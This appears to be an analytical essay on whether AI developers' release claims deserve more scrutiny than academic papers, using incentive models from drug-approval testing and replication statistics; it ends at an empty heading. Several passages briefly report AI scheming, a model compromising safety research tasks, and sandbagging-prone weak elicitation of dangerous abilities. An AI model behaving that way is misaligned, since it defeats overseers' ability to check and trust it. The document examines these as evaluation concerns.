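# Whether AI developers' safety and capability claims deserve more scrutiny than academic papers

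## The two kinds of claim and the question about them

AI developers, the companies that build large AI models, publish claims about what their models can do and how safe they are. Academic researchers publish papers about many of the same models and sometimes reach different conclusions. Suppose a company announces that its new model scores 90% on a test and poses a low risk of serious harm, while a university team reports in a medical journal that models of this kind fail at diagnosis. Each group chose its own test, ran it and wrote up the result, and each stands to gain if readers believe it. The question is how much scrutiny each claim deserves, where scrutiny means the independent evidence a reader demands before believing a claim or acting on it.

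Both halves of the example have counterparts from 2026. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) is Anthropic's release announcement for two versions of one model. In it, Anthropic credits the model with solving two open problems in black hole physics and formalising the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. The same page lists prices and discusses safety. For the previous version, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from a model acting against its makers' intentions as "low". In the academic paper *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026) tested 21 language models on 29 written patient cases and concluded that patients and hospitals cannot yet rely on such models without supervision.

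### How a paper reaches its reader

For the diagnosis paper, Rao and colleagues began with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing models. They took the tasks from the teaching cases in the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. Each case goes from first symptoms to treatment, with select-all-that-apply questions along the way. Medical students marked the models' answers against the manual's key.

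The team also had to decide on the elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools, settings and effort that testers use to draw out what a model can do. They switched off web search and any optional reasoning setting "in order to assess the base models only". They disclosed this, but a hospital using the same models could switch both on. At this stage only the team can stop a false statement, because nobody else has seen the work.

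They then submit a manuscript to a journal, whose editor can reject it or send it to outside specialists for peer review. Reviewers see the argument, the methods as the authors describe them and the results the authors chose to include. They do not usually watch the experiment or rerun it, and they cannot know about analyses the authors left out.

The *Peer Review File* of a 2026 *Nature Medicine* paper shows this in unusual detail. The paper found that general-purpose models outperform AI tools made for doctors. One reviewer objected that the study had used an OpenAI benchmark, let an OpenAI model grade the answers, and then found an OpenAI model among the top performers. The same reviewer could not find the exact prompts or sampling settings in the manuscript, or any check on whether the questions had appeared in the models' training data. Another reviewer could judge the benchmark only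 from OpenAI's own preprint (a paper posted before peer review).

In response, the authors collected 100 real queries from clinicians at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, and had 12 physicians score the answers without knowing which system wrote them. The general-purpose models averaged between 3.52 and 3.62 out of 4, compared with 3.17 and 3.24 for the two clinical tools, so the ranking stayed the same in a much better test than the original. The paper still passed review with some objections unresolved. The first reviewer still wanted a proper classification of errors. The other wanted a stronger warning about the OpenAI benchmark, but did not think it worth another round of review.

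That episode helps distinguish reproduction from replication, two words that people often use interchangeably. Reproduction means getting the same result from the same data and method. Another team would reproduce the paper's result if it put the original 1,000 benchmark questions to the same systems and got the same scores. Replication means testing the same claim with new data. The test with 100 hospital queries was roughly a replication, though the original authors ran it themselves.

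After a paper is published, anyone may try to replicate or refute its findings, and the journal can correct or retract it. In practice few people try. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes mainstream AI as a field where independent replications are uncommon and researchers have little incentive to break a published result, so findings that pass a cursory review become established in the literature. Later authors cite them, and each citation makes a finding look better supported without adding any evidence. Readers also see a skewed sample of results because of publication bias, the tendency of positive findings to be published more often than null or negative ones. A team that finds a new prompt improves diagnosis will submit the result, but might never have written it up if the prompt had made no difference.

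Journal reviewers have no say over press releases, and the one for the diagnosis paper strengthened the paper's claim. Rao and colleagues wrote that failure rates for differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that might explain a patient's symptoms, "often" exceeded 80%. They counted every answer that was not fully correct as a failure, so a list with one condition missing or one too many failed. Overall accuracy for the same models ranged from 81% to 90%. In the press release from the researchers' hospital system, Mass General Brigham's *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, "often" became "all of the models". The trade publication Becker's Hospital Review then ran *AI chatbots miss initial diagnoses 80% of the time*, which described answers that failed the strict marking rule as missed diagnoses. Overclaiming means stating a conclusion that is wider or stronger than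 the result supports, and the change from "often" to "all" is a small example.

### How a developer's claim reaches its reader

A developer claim starts with internal testing. Employees run the benchmarks and decide on the elicitation, often with a model that nobody outside the company can use yet. The company then chooses which results to publish. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, regard the benchmarks in release announcements as a curated subset of what companies run. Selective reporting means publishing the favourable results from a larger set, as a developer would if it ran forty benchmarks and published only the fifteen on which its model came first. Before publication, colleagues and managers can stop a false statement, but an outsider can do so only if the developer has invited one in.

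Developers put the chosen results into a release report, which here means any document a developer publishes about its model. One kind is the announcement, which is written for customers. Another is the model card, a summary that accompanies the model. Model cards vary greatly in quality. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) found cards for 498 of the 500 most downloaded models on the Hugging Face platform, but the safety passages often gave general disclaimers without describing how the model had been tested.

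A system card is a long technical report on how a company developed, tested and deployed an AI system. The card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for instance, combines Anthropic's own benchmark scores with results from a British government testing institute. A risk report sets out how much danger a developer believes its models pose. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) first addresses the threat of sabotage by a model, dividing its argument about that threat into numbered claims.

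No editor reviews the draft before it is published, and corrections come later, sometimes from the company itself. In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) amended the summary of the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card, which had given the alignment risk as "low" where the body of the card had "very low". It also admitted that it had described a change in the grading of one benchmark that the published runs did not yet include. These are small errors and the company logged them openly, but a reader of the first version could not have spotted the grading error.

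On release day, journalists have had little time with the model. In *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics*, published on the evening of the launch, Gangwar (2026) repeated Anthropic's speed and price figures and wrote that the model performs much better than any earlier Anthropic model. Baack and colleagues cite research finding that industry sources tend to lead coverage of AI and that the press often takes their claims at face value.

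Users are the first large group able to contradict the company. If a model writes bad code, programmers will notice within days. But users cannot check every claim. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the Norwegian research centre Simula, found that outsiders cannot reproduce several of the card's strongest benchmark results, because some depend on internal testing frameworks, very large computing budgets or configurations unavailable to customers. It also reports similar practices at OpenAI and Google.

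Regulators can also act after the fact. California's SB 53 law requires developers to publish how they assess and reduce risks from their own internal use of AI. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) argues that developers have "only weak incentives to mislead", since the written record would count against them if a claim later proved false. It also concedes that a developer could understate the risks of its internal models where no outsider can check.

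Most checks on a paper happen before publication, while most checks on a release report happen afterwards. Checking before publication takes time, so even a careful, correct finding can be about models that many people have stopped using. At the main AI conferences, five to six months pass between the submission deadline and publication, according to Baack and colleagues. The diagnosis study was published in April 2026, and the newest Anthropic model in it was Claude 4.5 Opus. By November, Anthropic was selling Fable 5.2.

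### What the authors gain

Academics gain posts, grants and citations from a striking result, and they may also have a stake in a particular method. Rao and colleagues introduced a new score, PrIME-LLM, which penalises uneven performance, and argued that it brings out differences that plain accuracy does not show. The score does spread the models further apart, but the two measures rank the 21 models in almost the same order, with a reported rank correlation of 0.98. The group's director proposes the score as a standard for developers and hospitals. None of this suggests bad faith, only that university authors, like AI developers, have an interest in promoting their work.

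Developers gain customers, investment, staff and regulatory goodwill from favourable claims. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) describes how: buyers use benchmark scores as stand-ins for abilities they cannot judge, adoption brings revenue, funders move capital towards high scorers, and regulators, who cannot observe a model's abilities directly, rely on leaderboards, technical reports and audits. One set of good scores can therefore help a developer with buyers, funders and regulators at once.

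The two groups of authors overlap heavily. Baack and colleagues found that 43.9% of the people who wrote the benchmarks developers highlighted in 2025 had industry affiliations and 39.0% had academic ones. Company researchers also publish on both sides of the medical dispute. *The Illusion of Readiness* (2025), written by Microsoft staff, showed that leading models often answer medical image questions correctly even when the image is removed, which casts doubt on the benchmarks the industry quotes. A year later, Microsoft claimed in a peer-reviewed study that its own system diagnoses more accurately than generalist physicians under simulated conditions, as IBTimes UK reported in *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026). Sorting claims by how they reached the reader therefore makes more sense than sorting them by who employs the author.

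### Two reasons to ask for more evidence

A reader might demand more evidence for a claim because its author is more likely to have distorted it, or because an error would do more harm. Either reason can apply without the other. Anthropic has an obvious motive to exaggerate when it advertises output "up to 30% faster", but a customer can time the model, and a misled one loses little. If a scrupulous team with nothing to sell mistakenly judged that a model cannot help anyone make a biological weapon, the harm could be terrible.

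Distortion and harmful errors also call for different remedies. To guard against distortion, it matters most that the person checking does not share the author's interest. Independence is not enough to guard against harmful errors, because even an honest author's claim needs more and harder tests, preferably by people trying to prove it wrong. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* cites the danger of such errors in arguing that safety results should stay provisional until they have survived hostile testing. AI Frontiers' *Smokescreen* is concerned with distortion, and compares AI companies' incentives with those of the tobacco industry. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) draws on both concerns. Its reviewers examined Google DeepMind's argument that a model was unable to scheme, meaning to pursue hidden goals while appearing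 to cooperate. They expected outside review to counter confirmation bias and conflicted incentives, and they found important gaps when they held the argument to the rigour that a deployment decision demands.

Capability claims and safety claims need separate treatment, in large part because of the harm that errors can cause. A capability claim concerns what a model can do, and one verified success can be strong evidence for it. Vague wording is still a problem. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed reporting standard, gives the example of reports that place a model "above human average" without defining which humans. A safety claim concerns what a model will not do in situations that nobody has tried yet, so a long run of harmless behaviour supports it only weakly. Anthropic raised its alignment risk rating from "very low" to "low", citing the uncertainty that followed disclosures of incidents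 during cybersecurity evaluations.

The developer's interest in elicitation also differs between the two kinds of claim. The company wants to draw out everything the model can do on a coding test, but on a test of dangerous abilities, a weak effort produces the more comfortable answer, whether or not anyone intended it. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* notes that outside evaluations sometimes suggest stronger capabilities than the companies' own. Framing also matters. The Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card includes a British government finding that Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks, but Simula's analysts complained that Anthropic had placed the finding quietly beneath a reassuring headline.

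### The main positions

Some people think developers need more scrutiny than academics because far more money depends on whether the public believes them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that independent auditors verify developers' safety claims using non-public information. Others think developers need less scrutiny because many users test a model as soon as it is released, while a mistaken paper can stand for years before anyone tries to replicate it.

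There is also a case for holding developers' claims and academic papers to the same rules. When the Chinese developer DeepSeek put its R1 model through peer review at *Nature*, one reviewer called it "a very welcome precedent", according to Macau Post Daily's *DeepSeek's R1 sets benchmark as first peer-reviewed major AI LLM*. Even after this review, *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper* asked what standards should apply when large models are presented as scientific achievements.

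The remaining position is that the answer depends on the type of claim. Customers can check a claim about coding speed themselves, but they have no access to a model that a company keeps for internal use. thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* points out one such model in Anthropic's August 2026 assessment.

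## Working out how much checking the incentives call for

A motive to exaggerate should worry a reader only if exaggerating benefits whoever makes the claim, and that depends partly on the check the claim has to pass. Economists and statisticians have worked out the arithmetic for drug approval, where a company pays for a clinical trial and can earn billions if the regulator accepts the result. *An economic theory of statistical testing* (Tetenov, 2016) treats the regulator's test as a way to discourage companies that already know their drug is useless. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) builds on that model. The regulator is the principal, who has to rely on a better-informed agent, the drug company. The same arithmetic applies to a lab submitting a paper or a developer publishing a release report, with editors, readers and customers in the regulator's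 place.

### When a false claim pays

Suppose a claimant pays C to test a claim and write up the result, and gains R if readers accept it. The claimant knows the claim is false, but it might still pass by luck. The probability of that is α, the false-pass rate. The claimant's average profit follows in a few steps:

1. With probability α the claim passes, and the claimant ends up with R − C.
2. With probability 1 − α the claim fails, and the claimant loses C.
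3. The average profit is therefore α(R − C) − (1 − α)C.
4. Multiplying out gives αR − αC − C + αC, which is just αR − C.
5. This is negative when α is less than C/R.

So a check deters a developer from making claims it knows are false only if the check's false-pass rate is below C/R. C includes only the extra cost of making the claim, not the cost of training the model, because the developer has spent that money whether or not it publishes the claim.

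It is reasonable to design a check around people who knowingly test false claims, because they have plenty of false claims to choose from. Tetenov (2014), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing and Private Information*, argued that the supply of bad ideas is almost unlimited. Anyone could think up thousands of worthless education reforms, and if testing them paid on average, people would test them. For drugs, Bates, Jordan and colleagues (2024), in *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science*, cite an estimate that 30,000 candidates are abandoned for every one that enters a final-stage trial. A check with α below C/R makes such candidates unprofitable to test, so its main effect is to deter people from testing them at all.

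### A lab and a developer

The dollar figures in this example are invented. A university lab spends $20,000 on a study, and a positive finding would be worth $100,000 to it in grants and career prospects. The limit is 20,000/100,000, or 0.2. The usual significance threshold in science gives an α of 0.05, well below the limit. A lab that knowingly tested a false claim would lose $15,000 on average.

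Now suppose the lab runs five independent analyses for the same $20,000 and reports the best one. For a false claim, each analysis has a 0.95 chance of coming out negative, so the chance that at least one comes out positive is 1 − 0.95^5, or about 0.23. That is over the limit, and the false claim now earns about $2,600 on average. The journal still sees a single result that is significant at 0.05. (Five analyses of one dataset would overlap in practice, so the real increase would be smaller.)

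The trick works only because the extra analyses are free. If each one cost another $20,000, the lab would be paying $100,000 for a 0.23 chance of winning $100,000. Viviano, Wüthrich and Niehaus, in *A model of multiple hypothesis testing*, give the general rule that a regulator should correct for the number of hypotheses to the extent that research costs do not rise with that number. Tetenov (2017), in *Statistical decision theory with economic incentives*, makes a similar point about repeating whole trials. If one trial of a useless drug loses money on average, paying for ten and picking the best loses money too. Rerunning a statistical analysis, or a benchmark with a different prompt, is much cheaper than rerunning a clinical trial, so both labs and developers can use the trick.

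The developer in this example spends $50,000 evaluating its model, and a good result would bring in $50 million of sales and investment, so its limit is 0.001. At an α of 0.05, which is four times stricter than the lab's incentives require but fifty times too weak for the developer's, a false claim would earn the developer about $2.45 million on average. The developer needs a stricter check even if its staff are as honest as the academics, because it stands to gain much more relative to the cost of trying.

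### What exposure changes

Bates and colleagues acknowledge that their drug calculations leave out lawsuits, damage to reputation and punishment for knowingly testing a useless product. To add these, suppose that after readers accept a false claim, they discover the truth with probability d, and the claimant then loses P, perhaps through a fine, refunds or departing customers. Acceptance is now worth R − dP on average, the claimant's average profit is α(R − dP) − C, and the limit on α becomes C/(R − dP). If dP is at least as large as R, false claims are unprofitable on average, however weak the check.

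Suppose the invented developer has a 90% chance of exposure and would lose $55 million if exposed. Then dP is $49.5 million, an accepted falsehood is worth only $500,000, and the limit rises from 0.001 to 0.1, so an ordinary test at 0.05 is strict enough. Likely exposure can therefore replace strict checking beforehand. For example, an outside check of a speed claim before release would add little, since customers can time the model themselves.

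However, the expected penalty, dP, has to cancel nearly all of the reward before the limit rises much. If dP is $25 million, half the reward, the limit rises only to 0.002. A test at 0.05 becomes sufficient only when dP reaches $49 million, 98% of the reward. If P is just large enough to reach that figure with a 90% chance of exposure, an 80% chance lowers the limit to about 0.008. For a claim about a model that never leaves the company, where the chance of exposure might be 5%, P would have to be $980 million for a test at 0.05 to be sufficient.

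Shi, Bates and Wainwright (2024), in *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents*, found the same steep curve in simulations where a useless product could earn less after approval than a good one, as it would if buyers gradually noticed it was useless. With the good product's reward fixed at 100, cutting the useless product's reward from 50 to 25 allowed a much looser test, while cutting it from 100 to 75 made far less difference.

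### The drug-approval figures

Real but rough figures exist for drugs. Bates and colleagues assumed that final-stage trials cost $50 million and asked what a company would earn on average if it sought US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approval for a placebo. They simplified the agency's practice into three rules.

| Approval rule | α | Profit if approved: $1 billion | $10 billion | $100 billion |
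|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two trials, both positive | 0.000625 | −$49 million | −$44 million | +$13 million |
| One trial, stricter threshold | 0.005 | −$45 million | $0 | +$450 million |
| Two trials, either positive | 0.0494 | −$1 million | +$444 million | +$4.9 billion |

The first rule is strict because a placebo has a 2.5% chance of looking beneficial in one trial, but only a 0.0625% chance of doing so in two. The third is looser than the FDA's usual practice, but the FDA did approve the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab after one trial with a significant result and one without. In every row, the rule goes from safe to exploitable as the prize grows.

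For an average drug, existing standards look stricter than incentives require. Tetenov divided an average trial cost of $119.2 million by an average profit of $802 million and got a limit of 14.9%. For drugs in the top tenth by sales, which sell 5.5 times as much as the average, the limit fell to 2.7%. Bates and colleagues reached a different result mainly because they assumed cheap trials and included rare blockbusters, the conditions most likely to attract someone trying to cheat.

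Checks can also be too strict. Hossain, Chen and Chen (2025), in *Strategic Hypothesis Testing*, model companies that choose how many patients to enrol as well as whether to run a trial. They found a critical value of α at which companies run trials for every product better than the existing treatment and for none that is worse. Lowering α further cannot deter more bad products, since none are being tested, but it does drive away good ones with modest revenue. Using public data on costs and sales, they found that the conventional 0.05 suits drugs with roughly median revenue. For a cancer drug earning about $5 billion, the critical value was between 0.1 and 0.2. They accept that a looser threshold might tempt the maker of a potential blockbuster, but reply that the market would usually expose an ineffective drug before it earned that much.

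A limit of 0.05 already deters the invented lab from publishing claims it knows are false. If journals held the lab to the developer's limit of 0.001, they would deter no more of these claims, but they would discourage labs from testing modest ideas that happen to be true.

### From a passed test to a belief

Besides deterrence, a reader needs to know how likely a claim is to be true once it has passed the test. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the answer. The odds that the claim is true after a pass equal the odds beforehand multiplied by the test's power, which is the chance that a true claim passes, and divided by α, the chance that a false claim passes.

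If 200 claims, half of them true, face a test with power 0.8, 80 of the true ones pass. With α at 0.05, five of the false ones pass too, so 80 of the 85 passing claims, or 94%, are true. With α at 0.23, the best-of-five figure, about 23 false claims pass and the share falls to 78%. If true claims also get five tries, nearly all of them pass, but the share is still only 82%.

Even odds are a generous starting point, and incentives can change them. In an example from Bates and colleagues, a trial costs $10 million and passes 5% of useless drugs (α = 0.05) and 80% of effective ones (power = 0.8). If approval is worth $100 million, a company with a useless drug loses $5 million on average by running the trial, so only effective drugs enter and every approved drug works. If approval is worth $1 billion, the same company gains $40 million on average, so useless drugs enter too. If there are 20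 useless drugs for every effective one, 56% of approved drugs are then useless. The test is the same in both cases, so a reader who knows only that a claim "passed at 0.05" can't tell how much to believe it.

### How much belief the stakes call for

How confident a reader needs to be in a claim before acting on it depends on what happens if the claim is wrong. Let B be the benefit of acting on a true claim, H the harm of acting on a false one, and p the probability that the claim is true. Acting is worthwhile on average when pB > (1 − p)H, or equivalently when p > H/(B + H). Shi and colleagues derive the same threshold for a regulator who wants to avoid a net loss in the worst case: the share of approvals that are false must not exceed B/(B + H).

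Combining this with Bayes' rule gives a second limit on α, which does not depend on anyone's motives. With even prior odds and a power of 0.8, the limit is 0.8 × B/H.

| Harm of a wrong acceptance, relative to the benefit of a right one | Belief needed | Highest acceptable α |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 0.8 |
| 10 times | 91% | 0.08 |
| 100 times | 99% | 0.008 |
| 1,000 times | 99.9% | 0.0008 |

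Two claims that a developer has equal reason to distort can require different levels of confidence. If both have the same C and R and pass the same test at 0.05, a reader who started from even odds believes each at 94%. Suppose the first claim is that a model writes code faster than its rivals. A customer who switches wrongly loses about as much as one who switches rightly gains, so 94% is plenty. The second claim is that the model cannot help anyone make a biological weapon. If wrongly accepting that claim would do a thousand times more harm than rightly accepting it does good, the reader needs 99.9%, so 94% is far too low.

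The same threshold would apply to a university paper making the second claim about the same model. Exposure also helps little with that claim, because people may discover the truth only after the harm has happened.

### Objections to the model

Most researchers and developers believe the claims they test, or at least hope they are true. In their paper on Bayesian inference, Bates and colleagues extend the formula for known falsehoods to such claimants. An unsure claimant who wants to make money will pay C only if the overall chance of passing is at least C/R. False claims can contribute at most α to that chance, so the share of accepted claims that are false is at most α divided by C/R. To keep that share to a quarter or less, a regulator should set α at a quarter of C/R. They also prove that the bound holds whatever claimants believe, as long as claimants as a group are not expected to lose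 money.

The invented lab fits this rule exactly, since a quarter of 0.2 is 0.05. Paying $20,000 for a chance at $100,000 is a real sign of confidence, but the developer's $50,000 is not, because almost anything would be worth trying with $50 million at stake. At an α of 0.05, the formula puts the developer's maximum share of false claims at 5,000%, which is above 100% and so gives no assurance. The appeal to good faith therefore works much better for the lab than for the developer, even if both are equally sincere.

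Penalties do not fully fix this. Suppose the developer facing a dP of $49.5 million thinks its claim has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being true. With a test at 0.05 and a power of 0.8, it would still make about $15,000 on average by going ahead, because the claim would be so valuable if true. A claim that passed would be about 98% likely to be false. Shi and colleagues describe a similar case with drugs. A trial costs $200 million, and a useless drug passes 5% of the time and would then earn $800 million, so a company that knew its drug was useless would lose $160 million on average. But if an effective drug would earn $50 billion, companies could profit on average from testing drugs that are very unlikely to work, and up to 94% of approved drugs could be useless. Exposure therefore deters lies better than it deters gambles, so a strict test is still needed for claims that developers think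 are unlikely but possible.

Shi and colleagues also show that a claimant who dislikes risk needs more confidence before taking a test, so the test can be looser. For a drug worth $25 billion and a single trial at the stricter threshold, their upper bound on false approvals falls from 38.8% for companies indifferent to risk to 22.9% for very cautious ones. I expect risk aversion to help less with large developers, for whom a $50,000 evaluation is a trivial expense, than with a lab that has risked a year's grant.

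Reputation is also missing from the original model, which Tetenov describes as a one-shot game. In practice, a developer sells its next model to the same customers, and a researcher may spend a whole career in one field. Lost future business belongs in P, but P counts only in proportion to the chance of exposure. Suppose the invented developer would lose $200 million of future business if caught. With a 30% chance of exposure, dP is $60 million and no false claim is profitable. With a 5% chance, dP is $10 million and the limit on α rises only from 0.001 to 0.00125. Similarly, an academic may have a career to lose, but the chance of exposure is low because few people try to replicate a typical finding.

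In practice, nobody knows R. Tetenov had no figures for individual drugs and had to use averages, and the value of a good benchmark score is even harder to estimate. A rough guess is enough for some purposes. If the developer's reward were between $5 million and $500 million, its limit would be between 0.01 and 0.0001, so a test at 0.05 would be too weak throughout that range.

A regulator can also avoid estimating R by letting the reward grow with the evidence. Bates and colleagues do this with e-values, which are scores for evidence that average no more than 1 when a claim is false. If the permitted reward is C multiplied by the score, a claimant recovers, on average, at most the cost of making a false claim. With a C of $50,000, a score of 20 would permit a reward of $1 million, and the full $50 million would require a score of 1,000. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive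 experimentation* (Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas, 2026) extends this to evidence that builds up over time, and shows how to keep false claims unprofitable even when the claimant can stop when the evidence looks best. It also cites related work on protecting users from an AI provider that secretly downgrades its model.

Shi, Wainwright and Bates (2025), in *Instance-Adaptive Hypothesis Tests with Heterogeneous Agents*, go further and offer claimants a menu of options, each with its own test threshold, cost and reward. If the menu is well designed, claimants' choices reveal how confident they are, and the regulator can be stricter with the less confident ones. All these schemes need someone who controls the reward. A drug regulator can limit sales, and a large customer could pay a developer in stages, but no one can ration the attention and investment that follow a launch.

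The hardest objection concerns honest error, such as weak elicitation that misses a dangerous ability. No value of C/R would deter that. The Bayesian and stakes calculations still apply, because they use the actual false-pass rate whatever its cause, but a reader has to know that rate to use them. In a well-run clinical trial, randomisation and statistical theory keep it near its stated value, but nothing guarantees this for a test of dangerous abilities. If poor elicitation lets half of all false safety claims through, a pass raises a reader's belief in the claim from 50% to only 62%, whoever ran the test. To find the real rate, someone would have to try the test on models that do have the ability and count how often it misses.

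## How often academic findings hold up

Nobody has directly measured how often peer review passes false findings, but researchers have retested peer-reviewed findings on new data and counted how many held up. *Meta-regression to explain shrinkage and heterogeneity in large-scale replication projects* gives the results of two early attempts, in which replications agreed with the original in 36% of 100 psychology studies and 61% of 18 economics experiments. A much larger project, Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence (SCORE), was funded by DARPA, the US military's research agency, and published its main results in *Nature* in April 2026. About half of the findings it retested held up.

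### How SCORE chose and tested its claims

Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, randomly drew 3,900 papers from 62 well-known journals in business, economics, education, political science, psychology and sociology. They sampled within each journal and year from 2009 to 2018, and selected claims that reported a positive result backed by a statistical test. They made 1,500 of the papers available for replication and looked for teams to replicate them. Teams started on 198 papers and finished 164, which contained 274 of the selected claims.

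The sample was no longer random once feasibility determined which papers got a team. Psychology made up 24.6% of the available papers but 35.4% of the finished ones. Nobody knows whether this raised or lowered the success rate, because the expensive studies that no team took on could be more or less reliable than the cheap ones.

Each team wrote a plan, using the original materials where it could get them, and outside reviewers criticised it before the work began. An original author joined the reviewers if one was willing. The team then registered the plan publicly, which made it hard to switch quietly to a more convenient analysis later. Some choices still had no obvious answer. If a 2009 study showed people a picture of President Obama, a team replicating it ten years later would have to choose between Obama and the current president, depending on whether the original claim was about Obama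 or about presidents.

The replications had a median sample of 545, compared with 206 in the original studies. If an original study had measured its effect correctly, the typical replication had a 99.6% chance of detecting it.

Replications of 151 of the 274 claims (55.1%) produced a significant result in the original direction. Some papers contributed many claims, so Tyner and colleagues also calculated the rate with each paper weighted equally, so that each claim from a four-claim paper counted as a quarter. On that basis, 49.3% of papers replicated, with a margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points. Another 40.4% showed no significant effect, and 9.7% showed a significant effect in the opposite direction. The rate ranged from 42.5% in economics to 63.1% in education, but those fields had only 24 and 13 papers, so chance could easily explain the gap.

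The median correlation also fell, from 0.25 in the originals to 0.10 in the replications, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The 99.6% figure holds only if the original effect size was correct. If the true correlation were 0.10, a replication with 545 people would detect it only about 65% of the time. Some of the failed replications therefore probably tested real effects that are much smaller than originally reported.

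### Why thirteen measures disagree

Tyner and colleagues applied thirteen definitions of success to the same replications and got success rates from 28.6% to 74.8%. A hypothetical pair of studies, built from SCORE's median values, shows how this can happen. The original study has 206 people and finds a correlation of 0.25, and the replication has 545 people and finds 0.10.

The replication is statistically significant, so it passes the usual test. But its 95% confidence interval, the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well, runs from about 0.02 to 0.18. The original value of 0.25 is outside that range, so the replication fails a test of whether the original size was right. The table applies five of the thirteen definitions to this pair.

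| Definition of success | Result for the example | Papers that passed in SCORE |
|---|---|---|
| Both studies pooled show a significant effect | Pass | 74.8% |
| The replication's estimate is within the range expected given the uncertainty of both studies | Pass, narrowly | 51.2% |
| The replication is significant in the same direction | Pass | 49.3% |
| The replication's estimate is inside the original's confidence interval | Fail | 38.6% |
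| The original's estimate is inside the replication's confidence interval | Fail | 28.6% |

Pooling the original and replication data gives the highest rate because it counts the original evidence again, and every original in the sample was positive. If journals published those originals because they were positive, the pooled estimate is biased too. Under the confidence-interval tests, a replication fails if its effect is either much larger or much smaller than the original. These tests can also pass imprecise studies too easily, because the intervals in those studies are wide enough to include almost any effect.

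The definitions also measure different things. The figure of about half applies to whether a second study would find an effect in the same direction. Anyone relying on the size of the effect, such as a school deciding whether a teaching method is worth its cost, has reason to be more pessimistic.

Even a good definition of replication success may not settle an individual case. In *Evaluation of replication success*, van Aert, van Assen and López-Nicolás (2026) studied how such measures perform with samples of the size SCORE used, and concluded that one original and one replication often contain too little information for a firm verdict. They then combined each pair of studies using several methods, some of which correct for the selection of positive originals. Depending on the method, they ruled out "no effect at all" in 59.2% to 81.3% of pairs. The corrected estimates of effect size were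 much closer to the replications than to the originals. These results suggest that exaggerated effects are even more common in these journals than nonexistent ones.

### Rerunning and reanalysing the original data

Reproduction takes less work than replication because it needs no new data. In *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioral sciences*, Miske, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) tried this for SCORE with a random sample of 600 papers. They searched for each paper's data and emailed the authors if they could not find it.

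Miske and colleagues got no data for most papers. They obtained the authors' data for 24.0% of the papers, and for 38 others they found the underlying sources, such as census records, and could try to rebuild the dataset. They assessed 143 papers. Their results matched the published numbers exactly in 53.6% of those papers and at least approximately in 73.5%. An approximate match allowed effects to differ by up to 15%.

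*Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (Center for Open Science, 2026) reports that when both data and code were shared, 77% of papers reproduced exactly and 91% at least approximately. When analysts had to rebuild the dataset, the figures fell to 11% and 38%. Failures with rebuilt datasets may be weak evidence of mistakes by the original authors, because analysts often had to guess at steps that the paper did not describe.

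The team confirmed the numbers in only 17.5% of the 600 papers, counting those without usable data. That figure better reflects how much of this literature an outsider can check. The 73.5% is a better guide to whether authors report their numbers accurately, though using it this way assumes that authors who share data are no more careful than those who don't.

Journals can make data more available by requiring authors to share it. Miske and colleagues found data for 87.5% of papers in journals with this requirement and 16.0% in journals with no such policy. Western University's *Can Published Findings Be Reproduced?* reports that the share of journals requiring data sharing rose from 27% in 2018 to 52% in 2025. Newer papers may therefore do better.

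A third SCORE team tested whether other analysts would reach the same conclusions from the same data. In *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, Aczel, Szaszi, Clelland and colleagues (2026) took one claim from each of 100 papers and gave the data to at least five analysts per claim, who worked independently and used whatever method they thought best. Of 504 reanalyses, 74% supported the original conclusion, 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found an effect in the opposite direction.

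Agreement on effect size was much lower. Only 34% of the new estimates were within 0.05 standard deviations of the original, and 57% were within 0.2. Every analyst reached the original conclusion for just 34 of the 100 claims. Analysts' self-rated expertise made no visible difference. Aczel and colleagues had excluded papers whose data they could not obtain or whose published numbers they could not reproduce, so agreement might well be lower across the full literature.

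In the same week, *Nature* published a more encouraging study of newer work. Brodeur, Mikola and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research*, examined 110 articles and found that more than 85% of claims were reproducible. When they varied the analysis, 72% of the significant estimates stayed significant in the same direction, and the median effect was 99% of its published size.

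The articles came from 12 prestigious journals in 2022 and 2023. All of the journals required authors to share data and code, and most employed a data editor to enforce the rule. Brodeur and colleagues call their sample "very selective" and suggest that it may give an optimistic upper limit on reproducibility. Their re-analyses mostly used the original data, in which an effect that looked large by luck would still look large, so the 99% does not contradict SCORE's shrinking effects.

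A paper with open data and clean code still needs replication. The Center for Open Science describes a companion study that combined SCORE's checks and found them only weakly related to one another. Human judgement was a better guide to replication. Two groups of people who forecast which findings would replicate were right 76% and 78% of the time.

### Why findings that passed peer review fail

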